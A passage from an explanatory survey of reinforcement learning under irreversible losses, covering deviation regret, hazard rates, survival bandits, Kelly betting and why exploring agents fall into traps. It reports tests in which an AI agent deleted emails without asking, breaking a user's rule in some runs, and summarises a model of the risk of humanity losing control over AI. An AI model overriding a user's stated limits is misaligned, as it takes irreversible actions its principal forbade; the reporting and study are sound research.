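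An agent can also fail in an environment whose rules never change. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) trained agents with proximal policy optimization to control a simulated swimming robot for 50 million steps without resetting the simulation. All ten runs improved at first but had failed by about 20 million steps. The researchers had saved copies of the networks during training, and the best of these would almost always have earned more reward from the situations the failed agents were in. An operator who keeps such copies could therefore restore a better one when performance collapses, at least if the environment hasn't changed too much since it was saved.

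### Deviation regret

Elelimy and colleagues argue that the usual measures don't suit agents that never stop learning. In a world much more complex than the agent, there may be no fixed policy that the agent could find and follow forever. If the agent can't return to earlier situations, a high average reward may also reflect luck in where it ended up. They propose judging an agent by how well it adapts to the situations it reaches, using a measure called *deviation regret*.

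A deviation is a systematic change to the agent's policy, such as always choosing a different action in one type of situation or following some fixed policy throughout. The calculation has three steps:

1. At each step of the agent's actual history, take the expected discounted reward over the next H steps if the agent applied the deviation from then on.
2. Subtract the expected discounted reward over the same steps if the agent continued as it was.
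3. Average the differences over all steps so far.

An agent does well if this average tends to zero or below for every deviation in a chosen set. In the swimming experiment, the set was the saved copies, and the failed agents had positive deviation regret.

One possible objection is that the measure leaves out the damage an agent did in getting to its present situation. Elelimy and colleagues give an example with two states, where staying put gives a reward of 1 per step in the first state and 2 in the second, and switching gives −10. An agent that starts in the second state and switches once to explore ends up in the first. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying there is worth 2 and switching back is worth −8, so an agent that stays has no deviation regret. Without discounting, however, the total reward from switching back catches up with that from staying after 12 steps, and over a million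 steps the agent that stays collects about one million instead of about two million. Elelimy and colleagues respond that it makes little sense to keep comparing the agent with a world it has already left, and that with a discount factor close enough to 1 (above 11/12 here), the measure does favour switching back.

That response doesn't help if the agent can't escape a trap. Deviation regret is measured only from the agent's current situation onward, so it is zero inside a trap, even if the agent loses 1 at every step forever. The measure therefore can't replace ordinary regret in the accounting identity or show whether the total benefit is growing. Elelimy and colleagues also concede that it can't rank agents. One agent's first move might lead to endless games of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always plays rock, and another's to games of Go against a strong player, so their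 deviation regrets would be measured in different situations.

Another objection is that the agent would have reached different situations if it had applied the deviation from the start. Elelimy and colleagues deliberately ignore this difference, which lets an agent estimate its deviation regret from its own record. Their proof that the estimate converges requires the agent to take every action with at least some fixed probability at every step, so the agent keeps giving up some reward forever.

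### When the agent can't see what it gained

All these agents observe the rewards they receive. The Alignment Forum essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) shows that without this information, an environment can be impossible to learn even if it never changes and contains no traps.

Her example has a starting state, a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0. The agent has two actions. From any state, one leads to the good state and the other to the bad state, but the agent isn't told which is which, and it receives the same observation at every step. An example is a program that chooses between two ways of packing glass, one of which always breaks it, and gets no feedback from customers.

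The agent can reach the good state from anywhere in a single step, so no mistake is permanent. But it cannot learn by experiment which action is right. If the two possibilities are equally likely, every policy earns an expected 0.5 per step after the start, while an agent that knew the right action would earn 1. If the bad state had a reward of −9 instead, every policy would lose an expected 4 per step, while an agent that knew the right action would still earn 1.

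Kosoy addresses this by assuming that rewards depend only on differences the agent could detect by some experiment, even one that is slow or loses reward. For example, a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight may not know which metal is heavier, but it can weigh a ball to find out. She proved that an agent's average loss per step tends to zero as its planning horizon grows, for a class of such problems with no traps and a limit on how long such an experiment takes on average.

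## Losses that end the process

Every guarantee so far assumes that the agent keeps running and can use what it has learned. Baumann and colleagues imagined a delivery robot with a 1 percent chance of being destroyed on every short trip. It could learn the route perfectly and still lose everything it would have earned later. For an agent like this, the long-run total depends on how the risk of irreversible loss changes over time, whether or not the agent can tell which actions carry that risk.

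### Hazard rate and survival probability

The *hazard rate* at a step is the probability that an irreversible loss happens at that step, given that none has happened before. The *survival probability* is the probability that no such loss has happened up to a given step. An agent that survives T steps has survived each of them in turn, so if h_t is the hazard at step t, the survival probability is

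S(T) = (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_T)

With a hazard of 10 percent at every step, it is 81 percent after two steps and 35 percent after ten.

As T grows, S(T) either falls to zero, making eventual ruin certain, or levels off above zero. If every hazard is below 1, S(T) levels off above zero exactly when the sum of the hazards is finite.

Suppose first that the sum is infinite:

1. For any h between 0 and 1, 1 − h is at most e^(−h).
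2. Multiplying these inequalities together shows that S(T) is at most e^(−(h_1 + … + h_T)).
3. The sum in the exponent grows without limit, so S(T) falls to zero.

Now suppose that the sum is finite:

1. From some step N onwards, the remaining hazards add up to less than one half.
2. The chance of surviving the steps before N is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive.
3. For an agent that has got that far, the chance of a fatal loss at any later step is at most the sum of the remaining hazards, which is less than one half.
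4. The agent therefore survives forever with at least half the probability from step 2.

A real agent's hazard usually depends on what it has done so far. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend the first half of the argument to this case in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*. If each risky step has a minimum hazard that holds whatever the agent's history, and these minimums sum to infinity, then the loss is certain to happen eventually. Shen and colleagues also point out that a hazard that always stays above zero doesn't by itself make the loss certain.

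One example is a language-model agent that forgets a safety rule. A user tells it to ask before deleting any email, talks about other things for a long time, and then asks it to continue cleaning the inbox. In tests based on 103 such scenarios, GPT-5.5 finished the task but broke the rule in 12.4 percent of runs when the rule appeared only far back in the conversation, and in 1.0 percent when the new request repeated it. If those rates applied to every task, the agent would complete ten tasks without a violation 27 percent of the time at the first rate and 90 percent at the second. Many such violations can be undone, so the risk of a permanent loss would be lower.

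A record without ruin can't show that the hazards have a finite sum. An agent with a constant hazard of 0.3 percent per step is certain to be ruined eventually, but it still has a 5 percent chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

### Three agents that gain 1 per step

Suppose an agent gains 1 at every step it survives, and nothing afterwards.

With a constant hazard of 1/1000, the hazards sum to infinity, so eventual ruin is certain. The expected total benefit is 0.999 + 0.999² + 0.999³ + …, which is 999.

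With a hazard of 1/(t + 1), the risk of ruin is 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, and so on. The probability of surviving T steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × T/(T + 1), which simplifies to 1/(T + 1). Ruin is again certain, but the expected total is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which is infinite.

With a hazard of 1/(t + 1)² at step t, the risks are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, and so on. The probability of surviving T steps is (T + 2)/(2(T + 1)), which approaches one half as T grows. Most of the risk comes early, since the probability has already fallen to 55 percent after ten steps.

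| Hazard at step t | Chance of surviving 1,000 steps | Chance of surviving forever | Median life | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 37% | 0 | 693 steps | 999 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 0.1% | 0 | 1 step | infinite |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 50% | 50% | half of runs never end | infinite |

The agent with hazard 1/(t + 1) has an infinite expected total, while the agent with constant hazard has a finite one. But if the two ran side by side, the first would finish with the higher total only about 6 times in 1,000. Its expected total is infinite only because of very rare, very long runs. About one run in a million lasts a million steps, and each tenfold increase in length adds about 2.3 to the expected total, however unlikely runs of that length are. The average total across a group of these agents would rise roughly as the logarithm of the group's size, but this is of little use to someone with only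 one agent.

The expected total also does not distinguish an agent that is certain to stop from one that has an even chance of gaining forever. For a single deployed agent, the survival probability is more informative. The expected total of the agent with hazard 1/(t + 1)² grows by about one half per step because the total grows by 1 per step forever in half of the runs and eventually stops growing in the other half.

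### How fast fatal mistakes must become rarer

When an agent can recover from its mistakes, its cumulative benefit grows without limit as long as its long-run error rate is below break-even. Fatal mistakes have to become rare much faster. If every mistake is fatal, the agent's risk of ruin at each step equals its error rate at that step. An error rate of 0.5/t at step t would produce only about 7 recoverable mistakes in a million steps. If those mistakes are fatal, ruin is eventually certain, and the agent has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of lasting a million steps. With an error rate of 0.5/t², it has a 36 percent chance of surviving forever.

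If only some mistakes are fatal, their share affects how long the agent lasts but not whether ruin is certain. Suppose the error rate is 0.5/t and one mistake in a hundred is fatal. The agent still can't last forever, but it has a 93 percent chance of surviving a million steps, and its chance of survival doesn't fall to one half until about step 10^60. For an agent with a planned lifetime, the sum of the hazards over that lifetime therefore matters more than whether the infinite sum converges. When the hazards are small, the survival probability is close to e raised to the negative of that sum.

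A catastrophe does much less harm if the agent can start again. *On Completion Times under Memoryless Catastrophe* (Wang and Lu, 2026) studies tasks in which each step carries a fixed risk of wiping out all progress. With a risk of 1/1000 per step, a task that needs 1,000 uninterrupted steps takes about 1,720 steps on average, including restarts. If the catastrophe were permanent, the agent would finish only 37 percent of the time. But the delay grows exponentially with the length of the task, so a task that needs 10,000 uninterrupted steps takes about 22 million on average.

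### Losses that draw down a reserve

Often the process ends only after several losses have used up a reserve, such as a firm's cash. In the classic model, gambler's ruin, the agent wins 1 with probability p at each step and otherwise loses 1.

Let r be the probability that an agent with a reserve of 1 eventually goes broke. It loses the first bet, and with it the whole reserve, with probability 1 − p. If it wins, it has 2, and to go broke it has to fall from 2 to 1 and then from 1 to 0, each of which happens with probability r. So r = (1 − p) + p × r². The solutions are 1 and (1 − p)/p, and when p is above one half the smaller one is correct. An agent with a reserve of B has to fall by one unit B times, which gives

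chance of ruin = ((1 − p)/p)^B

With a 0.6 chance of winning each bet, the agent goes broke 67 percent of the time from a reserve of 1, but only 1.7 percent of the time from a reserve of 10. It can lose any bet, but if it survives, its reserve grows by an average of 0.2 per bet. The chance of going broke at each step, given survival so far, then falls fast enough that its sum over all steps is finite. If the chance of winning each bet is one half or less, the agent is certain to go broke from any reserve.

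A smaller advantage requires a much larger reserve. With a 0.51 chance of winning, keeping the risk of ruin below 2 percent takes a reserve of 98. Larger bets have the same effect as a smaller reserve. An agent with a reserve of 10 that bets 2 at a time has the same risk of ruin as one with a reserve of 5 that bets 1, so at p = 0.6 its risk rises from 1.7 to 13 percent.

### Learning the odds from a limited reserve

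The gambler's chance of winning is fixed, but *The Survival Bandit Problem* considers an agent that has several options with unknown odds and must draw on its reserve to try them. The agent stops after T steps or when the reserve runs out, whichever comes first. The starting reserve is small compared with T.

The researchers compare policies by a regret rate. The regret rate of policy A relative to policy B is B's expected total reward after T steps minus A's, divided by T, as T grows without bound. If this ratio keeps fluctuating, they use the highest level it keeps approaching. A positive rate means that A falls behind B by an amount proportional to T. In an ordinary bandit, some policies, such as UCB1, never have a positive rate relative to any other policy. They proved that no policy can achieve this when the agent can go broke.

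The proof uses only the first step. Suppose a program has a reserve of 3 and two suppliers. Each order earns 1 or loses 1, and the probability of earning 1 is 0.6 with the better supplier and 0.5 with the worse one. A program that always used the better supplier would survive 70.4 percent of the time. If it placed its first order with the worse supplier and all later orders with the better one, it would survive 67.9 percent of the time. Survivors earn an average of 0.2 per order, so over a million orders the wrong first choice lowers the expected total by about 4,900. In an ordinary bandit, the same mistake would lower the expected total by 0.2. Since the program knows nothing when it places its first order, every policy has some problem on which it is likely to choose wrongly, and better choices later cannot restore the lost chance of survival.

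The researchers therefore look for a policy that is *Pareto-optimal*, which means that any policy that beats it on one problem does worse than it on another. Theirs works as follows:

1. Divide the reserve equally among the options.
2. Choose among the options by upper confidence bounds, but stop using an option once it has lost its share.
3. Each time the reserve has grown by a certain large amount, return to step 1 with the larger reserve, so that the options the agent gave up on get another chance.

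With only the first two steps, the agent goes broke if every option loses its share. The probability of this is the product of the options' separate ruin probabilities. With the two suppliers and a reserve of 10, each supplier's share is 5. The worse supplier has even odds and would eventually lose its share, and the better one loses its share 13 percent of the time, so the risk of ruin is 13 percent. If the agent were told at the start which supplier was better, it could use the whole reserve on that one, and the risk would be only 1.7 percent. The researchers proved that no policy can reduce this difference on some problems without increasing it on others.

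Without step 3, an agent may drop the best option after a few early losses and never return to it. Step 3 corrects this at little extra risk, because the reserve is large by then. Agents that survive earn close to the best possible average. The proof that the whole policy is Pareto-optimal assumes that every reward is −1, 0 or 1, and that the agent knows T in advance and uses it to set the amount of growth in step 3.

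The number of steps, T, matters because the safest option may not be the most profitable one. In the researchers' simulations, one option won 50 percent of the time and lost 40 percent, for an average gain of 0.1. Another won 10 percent of the time and lost 5 percent, for an average gain of 0.05. With a reserve of 9, always using the more profitable option leads to ruin 13 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent for the safer one. An agent that knew these odds would build up its reserve with the safer option before switching to the more profitable one, and the best time to switch depends on how many steps remain.

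A third option lost on average. In 200 runs of 20,000 steps each, the new policy went broke in 4.5 percent of runs, compared with 10 percent for a standard upper-confidence-bound algorithm and 30 percent for a version of Thompson sampling, which chooses options by sampling from probability distributions over their average payoffs. The policy without step 3 went broke in 5.5 percent of runs, close to the 6.4 percent that the product formula predicts.

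Veroutis and Godin (2024), in *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods*, penalized an agent for going broke. The agent estimates the effect of each option by replaying its past rewards in random order, and it aims for the highest expected final reserve minus the penalty times the chance of going broke. In a simulation with a starting reserve of 0.5, it survived 35 percent of runs with no penalty and 74 percent with a penalty of 100. The average final reserve, counting failed runs as zero, rose from 1.49 to 1.84. Raising the penalty to 1,000 hardly changed survival and lowered the average reserve to 1.74.

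Adding a penalty could not raise the expected final reserve of an agent that already maximised it exactly. The increase from 1.49 to 1.84 therefore shows that errors in the agent's estimates led it to make worse choices, probably because a handful of past rewards gives little information about rare losses. Extra caution partly corrected for these errors.

### Gains that multiply

In the coin-tossing game of Baumann and colleagues, an agent that staked everything on each toss typically lost money although its expected wealth grew. Staking a smaller share can prevent this. Suppose an agent bets a fixed share f of its wealth in every round, at even odds and with a 0.6 chance of winning. Each win multiplies its wealth by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f. Expected wealth grows by a factor of 1 + 0.2f per round, so it is highest if the agent bets everything every time. But a typical run of 100 rounds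 has 60 wins and 40 losses, and its growth per round is

(1 + f)^0.6 × (1 − f)^0.4

The table shows what happens to a starting wealth of 100.

| Share bet in each round | Growth of expected wealth per round | Growth of typical wealth per round | Expected wealth after 100 rounds | Typical wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | 724 | 450 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% | 5,050 | 749 |
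| 50% | 10% | −3.3% | 1.4 million | 3 |
| 100% | 20% | total loss | 8.3 billion | 0 |

The wealth of an agent that bets half of what it has on every round never reaches zero, but almost certainly shrinks towards zero in the long run, even though every bet is in the agent's favour.

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out in 1956 what share of its wealth an agent should bet for the fastest long-run growth. At even odds, that share is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which here is 0.6 − 0.4, or one fifth. The agent has to know its chance of winning to use Kelly's rule, and overestimating it does more harm than underestimating it. An agent that believes the chance is 0.7 bets 40 percent of its wealth and slowly loses money. One that believes the chance is 0.55 bets 10 percent and still gets three quarters of the best growth rate. An agent that is still learning its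 chance of winning therefore has a reason to bet less than its best estimate suggests.

Researchers disagree about whether the growth rate is the right thing to maximise. Leo Breiman showed in 1961 that an agent following Kelly's rule almost certainly ends up ahead of one that follows an essentially different strategy, and stays ahead. Supporters of maximising growth, such as the physicist Ole Peters, also argue that an agent goes through only one sequence of rounds, so an average over imagined parallel runs is irrelevant to it.

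The economist Paul Samuelson objected that being almost certainly ahead is not the same as being better off. In expected-utility theory, an agent assigns a value, or utility, to each possible final wealth and maximises the average of those values. Kelly's rule does this only if utility is the logarithm of wealth. An agent that values every extra unit equally should bet everything each time, because the enormous gain from winning every round outweighs the losses in all other cases. A more cautious agent, whose utility is −1/wealth, should bet about 10 percent of its wealth. Playing more rounds doesn't change either answer. It makes Kelly's rule less likely to fall behind, but the rule can fall further behind when it does, and how much that matters depends on the agent's preferences.

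Samuelson was right that the growth rate doesn't determine how much risk an agent should accept. But regardless of the agent's preferences or the expected value, the total in a single run almost certainly grows without limit if typical wealth grows, and almost certainly doesn't if typical wealth shrinks.

### Discounting as a constant hazard

A constant hazard h, the chance that the process ends at each step, is equivalent to a discount factor of 1 − h, as in the earlier example of a 1 percent chance and a discount factor of 0.99. The agent is still running after t steps with probability (1 − h)^t, which is also the weight that a discount factor of 1 − h gives to a reward t steps ahead. Every policy therefore has the same value under both descriptions, so the best policy is also the same.

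A discount factor can represent a hazard correctly only if the hazard doesn't depend on what the agent does. Suppose the delivery robot's designer represents the 1 percent danger on the short route only by a discount factor of 0.99. The factor applies equally to both routes, so the robot compares 90 points per trip with 80 and always takes the short route. If the designer had included the danger in the model of the short route, the robot could have calculated that the safe route earns more in the long run.

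The agent or its designer must also know the hazard. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, use a 1998 result by Peter Sozou for a hazard that is constant but unknown. If the hazard comes from an exponential distribution with mean k, the average chance of surviving t steps is 1/(1 + kt). This is *hyperbolic* discounting, which falls more slowly than exponential discounting at long delays. Experimenters have observed it in people, rats and pigeons.

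With a known hazard of 1/1000 per step, an agent survives 10,000 steps in about 1 of 22,000 runs. If the hazard is unknown but averages 1/1000, the chance is 1 in 11, because some agents have a very low hazard. The expected total also rises from about 1,000 to infinity, though every agent is still certain to fail eventually.

With k = 1, Sozou's formula gives 1/(1 + t), which is also the survival probability of the agent with hazard 1/(t + 1). A falling failure rate in a group of agents therefore doesn't prove that any of them has become safer. The rate can also fall because the most dangerous agents tend to fail first, leaving those that were safer from the start.

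### Hazard that falls as safety knowledge grows

Some economists use the same mathematics for the development of AI itself. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the irreversible loss is humanity's loss of control over AI. An AI laboratory divides its computing power between customers, research that makes its models more capable, and safety research. The hazard per month is

(state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

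*State hazard* is the danger per month of having a model of a given capability in use. *Step hazard* is the danger per unit of new capability, which arises because each stronger model has unknown properties. In a warehouse, state hazard would be the risk of running a machine for another month, and step hazard would be the risk of installing a new one. Increasing S, the stock of safety knowledge, by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) halves both hazards.

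Gan's main scenario assumes a 75 percent probability of catastrophe if development runs at full speed for 18 months. Gan takes this figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published *How to pace the US frontier* in 2026, and notes that other estimates are much lower, including medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. Gan also assumes that safety research reduces all later hazard by 8.3 percent per month, so that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe to 40 percent, which matches another of the AI Futures Project's judgments.

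A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), shows that the benefit of moving some computing power from customers to safety research depends on the starting probability of catastrophe. The move lowers a 75 percent probability to 51 percent and a 25 percent probability to 14 percent, although it roughly halves the sum of the hazards in both cases.

Slower development means more months at each level of capability, which increases the total state hazard but leaves the total step hazard unchanged. A slowdown therefore lowers the risk only if the laboratory learns enough in the extra time to offset that increase. In one of Gan's examples, a limit on capability research extends the 18 months to 30. If safety research produced nothing, the limit would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

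Whether a short pause helps depends on when it happens. A pause reduces later hazard in proportion to how fast safety knowledge grows, but it adds the hazard of keeping the present model in use. At the start of the scenario, when models are weak and nearly all the danger lies ahead, a month's pause removes about 0.12 from the sum of later hazards and adds only 0.002. From about month 16, it adds more than it removes, assuming safety research continues at its usual rate and the laboratory then resumes its original path.

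Limiting the monthly hazard doesn't keep the sum of the hazards over time finite. Gan cites an example from the AI Futures Project in which the limit is 1 percent per month for each company. A company that stayed at that limit would have a 70 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years.

Gan's main scenario counts danger only until the end of the development period. If the danger continued after that, safety knowledge would have to keep growing for the hazards to have a finite sum. Suppose capability stops rising when the hazard is 4.9 percent per month, the limit in Gan's scenario. If safety knowledge keeps growing at the assumed rate, the later hazards add up to 0.57, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe forever is 56 percent. If safety research stops, catastrophe will eventually happen. Catastrophe is also certain if safety knowledge grows only as the logarithm of time,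 because the hazard then falls as 1/t. If safety knowledge grows twice as fast as that, the hazard falls as 1/t² and its sum is finite.

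## Why an unaided learner cannot be sure of avoiding traps

An agent's chance of surviving forever depends on how quickly its risk of making a fatal mistake falls. It can learn to avoid recoverable mistakes by making them, but it can't use what it learns from a fatal one. To keep the risk low, it has to know which actions are dangerous before it tries them.

### Heaven or Hell

Plaut and colleagues call the simplest case the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever and the other to a reward of 0, and the agent cannot tell which is which. For example, a program might have to start a machine with one of two unlabelled switches, one of which wrecks the machine.

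Suppose the agent takes the first action with probability q:

1. If the first action leads to Heaven, the agent chooses wrongly with probability 1 − q. It then earns nothing in T steps when it could have earned T, so its expected regret is (1 − q)T.
2. If the first action leads to Hell, the agent chooses wrongly with probability q, and its expected regret is qT.
3. The two regrets add up to T, whatever q is. Their average is T/2, so at least one of them is T/2 or more.

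An agent that tosses a coin has an expected regret of T/2 in both worlds. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) points out that an agent that always takes the first action has a regret of 0 in one world and T in the other. A better learning algorithm wouldn't help, because the agent has no evidence before it acts and can't use any it gets afterwards. If the two actions were options in a bandit, the agent would lose only a single reward by finding out which was better.

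Partial knowledge reduces the regret but leaves it linear. An agent that chooses correctly with 99 percent probability has an expected regret of 0.01T, or 10,000 after a million steps.

The effect on net benefit depends on how bad Hell is. If the reward there is 0 per step, an agent that guesses still earns T/2 on average. If it is −9 per step, the agent loses 4 per step on average. No single run matches these averages, because the agent receives either 1 per step forever or Hell's reward forever.

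### What each way out assumes

The argument has four premises: the mistake is permanent, the agent's score counts the consequences of its first choice, the agent knows nothing in advance, and nobody helps it. Plaut and colleagues group earlier work by the assumption it uses to avoid the problem, and each assumption removes one premise.

| Way out | Premise it gives up | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Make every mistake reversible | The mistake is permanent | Recoverable environments, as for UCRL2; regular resets |
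| Compare the agent only with what it can still achieve | The score includes the first choice | Some forms of episodic regret; asymptotic optimality |
| Tell the agent about the dangers | The agent knows nothing in advance | A list of forbidden actions; a policy known to be safe |
| Let the agent ask | Nobody helps | A mentor |

The second way around the problem is to measure regret differently, which does not remove the traps. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes a version of episodic regret that compares the agent in each episode with the best policy available given its earlier actions. An agent that falls into a trap in the third episode therefore has no regret in the fourth. Kosoy notes that algorithms with sublinear regret of this kind in enough different environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

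She concludes that an agent can't avoid traps without prior knowledge. For any task that people can do, someone already has that knowledge, so the difficulty is transferring it to the agent. Designers can write it down as a formal specification or involve a person while the agent learns. She prefers the second option because much human knowledge is intuitive and hard to formalise.

### Optimal from here on

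*Asymptotic optimality* is the best-known standard that judges an agent only by what it can still achieve. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined it using the value of a policy, which is the discounted reward the policy will earn from the present step onwards, scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1. At each step, they take the gap between the highest value any policy could achieve from the agent's present situation and the value of the agent's own policy. An agent is

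- *strongly asymptotically optimal* if this gap tends to zero in every environment of a given class;
- *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of the gap over all steps so far tends to zero in every environment of the class.

A weakly optimal agent can make serious mistakes forever, provided the share of its time they take up shrinks toward zero. For example, an agent that picks a worthless option on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on meets the weak condition in its own environment, but it fails the strong one because the gap between its performance and the optimum returns at each of those steps.

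Both conditions depend only on the agent's future performance, so an agent in a trap counts as optimal because it can do no better from there. Lattimore and Hutter noticed this problem themselves and thought it unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments where mistakes can be permanent.

The problem disappears if the agent can always recover. Leike compares an agent that follows the best policy from the start with one that acts as badly as possible until step t and then switches to the best policy. If the difference in value between them at step t tends to zero as t grows, an agent that is asymptotically optimal on average over its possible runs also has sublinear regret, provided its discount function meets some technical conditions.

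### Why such an agent has to try everything

Asymptotic optimality asks for much less than sublinear regret, so one might hope that an agent could achieve it and still avoid traps. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that this is impossible under three premises:

- **Any computable environment is possible.** The class includes every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including those with traps and those whose rules change.
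- **The agent has a guarantee.** It is asymptotically optimal in every one of these environments.
- **There is no Heaven.** Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and no course of action in the real environment brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to 1. Single rewards of 1 may still occur, even infinitely often.

Under these premises, every event either happens or becomes permanently inaccessible, with probability 1. The event can be anything, including the agent's destruction.

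The main step of the proof is that the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose a strongly optimal robot regularly passes an unlabelled button.

1. Assume that the robot presses the button three times and never again.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the fourth press, and then pays a reward of 1 at every step forever. A computer could calculate its probabilities too, so the guarantee covers it.
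3. Without a fourth press, the robot sees exactly the same things in both environments. It therefore behaves in the same way in the second one and never presses again.
4. Because the real environment has no Heaven, the robot's value stays below 1 by some margin, in both environments. In the second one, a single press would give it a reward of 1 forever, so the gap never closes.
5. The robot is therefore not optimal in the second environment, which contradicts the guarantee. The same argument rules out any other final number of presses, so the robot has to press the button infinitely often.

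The argument also works for plans of several steps, which the proof builds up one step at a time. For a weakly optimal agent, the opportunity must recur in a lasting share of all steps.

Suppose each press of the button has a 1 percent chance of destroying the robot. If the robot can keep reaching the button, the risks add up to infinity, so it is certain to be destroyed eventually.

One of the researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great opportunity. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

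### What "inaccessible" covers

The robot escapes destruction only if destruction becomes inaccessible. In the theorem for strongly optimal agents, an event is accessible if the agent forever keeps returning to some recognisable situation where a fixed plan of limited length would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. Destruction could become inaccessible because the button breaks, someone removes it, or the robot loses its arm.

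Cohen and colleagues call an agent *incapacitated* if it can no longer destroy itself. They reason that an advanced agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, would have to lose much of its ability before this became true. They make an exception for chess programs, which could never destroy themselves. The same exception covers an agent whose designers keep everything dangerous out of its reach. The theorem is no cause for concern for such an agent, but its designers need to know the dangers in advance.

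An event also counts as inaccessible if the chance of causing it shrinks towards zero. If the chance that a press destroys the robot fell quickly enough from one press to the next, those chances would have a finite sum, and the robot could press the button forever with a positive chance of survival.

The theorem doesn't specify when the event happens. An agent that explores less and less often can be certain to face ruin eventually and still be very likely to survive any period its owner cares about.

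### Agents that meet the standard

Lattimore and Hutter proved that an agent that never acts at random cannot be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments if its discount function is computable. Leike stresses that their result does not cover agents that do act at random, so the theorem for strongly optimal agents may still apply to some of them. An agent that never acts at random either keeps exploring for long stretches, and so repeatedly falls short of optimal, or eventually stops and misses rewards that it could reach only through a long stretch of exploration. An agent that acts at random can explore with a probability that tends to zero, but slowly enough that the probabilities over time sum to infinity.

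Cohen and colleagues describe three agents that meet some version of the standard. *Thompson sampling* picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, then picks again. *BayesExp* explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold that falls over time. *Inq* explores at random, more often when it expects to learn more, and is strongly optimal with ordinary discounting. All three keep trying everything even if the environment contains a Heaven.

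In an experiment, approximate versions of these agents explored a grid of 100 cells. Some cells gave rewards of 1, and about a fifth contained traps that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The agents initially assigned each unknown cell a one-in-four chance of being a trap, but they still explored until they fell into one. An agent that left its exploration to a mentor avoided the traps. The agents planned only six steps ahead and the results are averages over 20 runs, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but does not test its limits.

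The theorem generally doesn't apply to simpler agents that explore at random on a fixed schedule, because they aren't optimal in all computable environments. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t may never discover something that is visible only at rare moments. But these agents can still fall into traps, because an agent that chooses at random among all actions will sometimes choose the fatal one.

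### Agents that stop exploring

The theorem does not apply to an agent that gives up the guarantee. A *Bayes-optimal* agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible environment. It updates these probabilities as evidence comes in and always follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward, so it explores only if it expects exploration to be worthwhile.

Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always earns 0.5. The second either earns 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or earns 0 forever. Under the agent's prior, the second action earns 0 forever with probability one half and already earns 1 with probability one quarter. The remaining quarter is spread over switches to 1 at later steps. The discount factor is 0.9.

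At the start, the agent compares two plans. Using only the first action has a value of 0.5. Trying the second action once, and staying with it only if it earns 1, has a value of

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

so the agent has a reason to explore. Suppose it tries the second action again at step 100 and earns nothing. The probability that this action will never earn anything is then 102/103. If it earns nothing at later tests either, this probability only rises, and one more test has a value of at most about 0.455, which is less than 0.5. The agent therefore never tries the second action again.

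If the second action starts to earn 1 at step 200, the agent never finds out, because it never tries that action again. Its regret grows by 0.5 per step, and after a million steps the agent has earned about 500,000 instead of about a million, though its total still grows without limit. Leike reports a general result by Laurent Orseau, who called it the "good enough effect". For any Bayes-optimal agent that considers all computable environments possible, there is an environment in which its value stays one half below the best achievable value forever.

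Settling for a good option is often sensible. Leike describes a bandit problem in which one option always gives a reward slightly below 1. Of the n other options, one gives 1 and the rest give 0, but the agent doesn't know which one is best. With 1,000 other options and a sure reward of 0.99, a Bayes-optimal agent that has 1,000 steps takes the sure reward and has a regret of 10. Thompson sampling tries about 500 worthless options on average before it finds the best one.

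But a bad prior can make a Bayes-optimal agent settle for almost any policy. Leike describes *dogmatic* priors, under which the agent is nearly certain that any departure from a particular policy leads to Hell. As long as that policy keeps earning something, the agent never tests this belief. If the policy predicts only every third binary digit correctly, the agent does worse than a coin toss, which would be right half the time. If it gained 1 for each correct prediction and lost 1 for each wrong one, its total would fall by a third per step on average, forever.

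In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, Wei Dai asked why the researchers hadn't recommended a Bayes-optimal agent instead. Cohen replied that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior, so knowing that an agent is Bayes-optimal is little help in predicting how much it will explore. Such an agent balances learning against safety, but whether the balance is right depends on its prior.

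### How strong the other premises are

The no-Heaven premise holds in most tasks that involve chance. If the best supplier delivers 60 percent of orders on time, and each timely delivery earns 1, no policy has a long-run value near 1. The premise can fail if the agent can do its task perfectly. For example, an agent that uses the halving algorithm eventually stops making mistakes. If it then earns the highest possible reward at every step, no untried action could offer more, so it can stop exploring without losing its guarantee.

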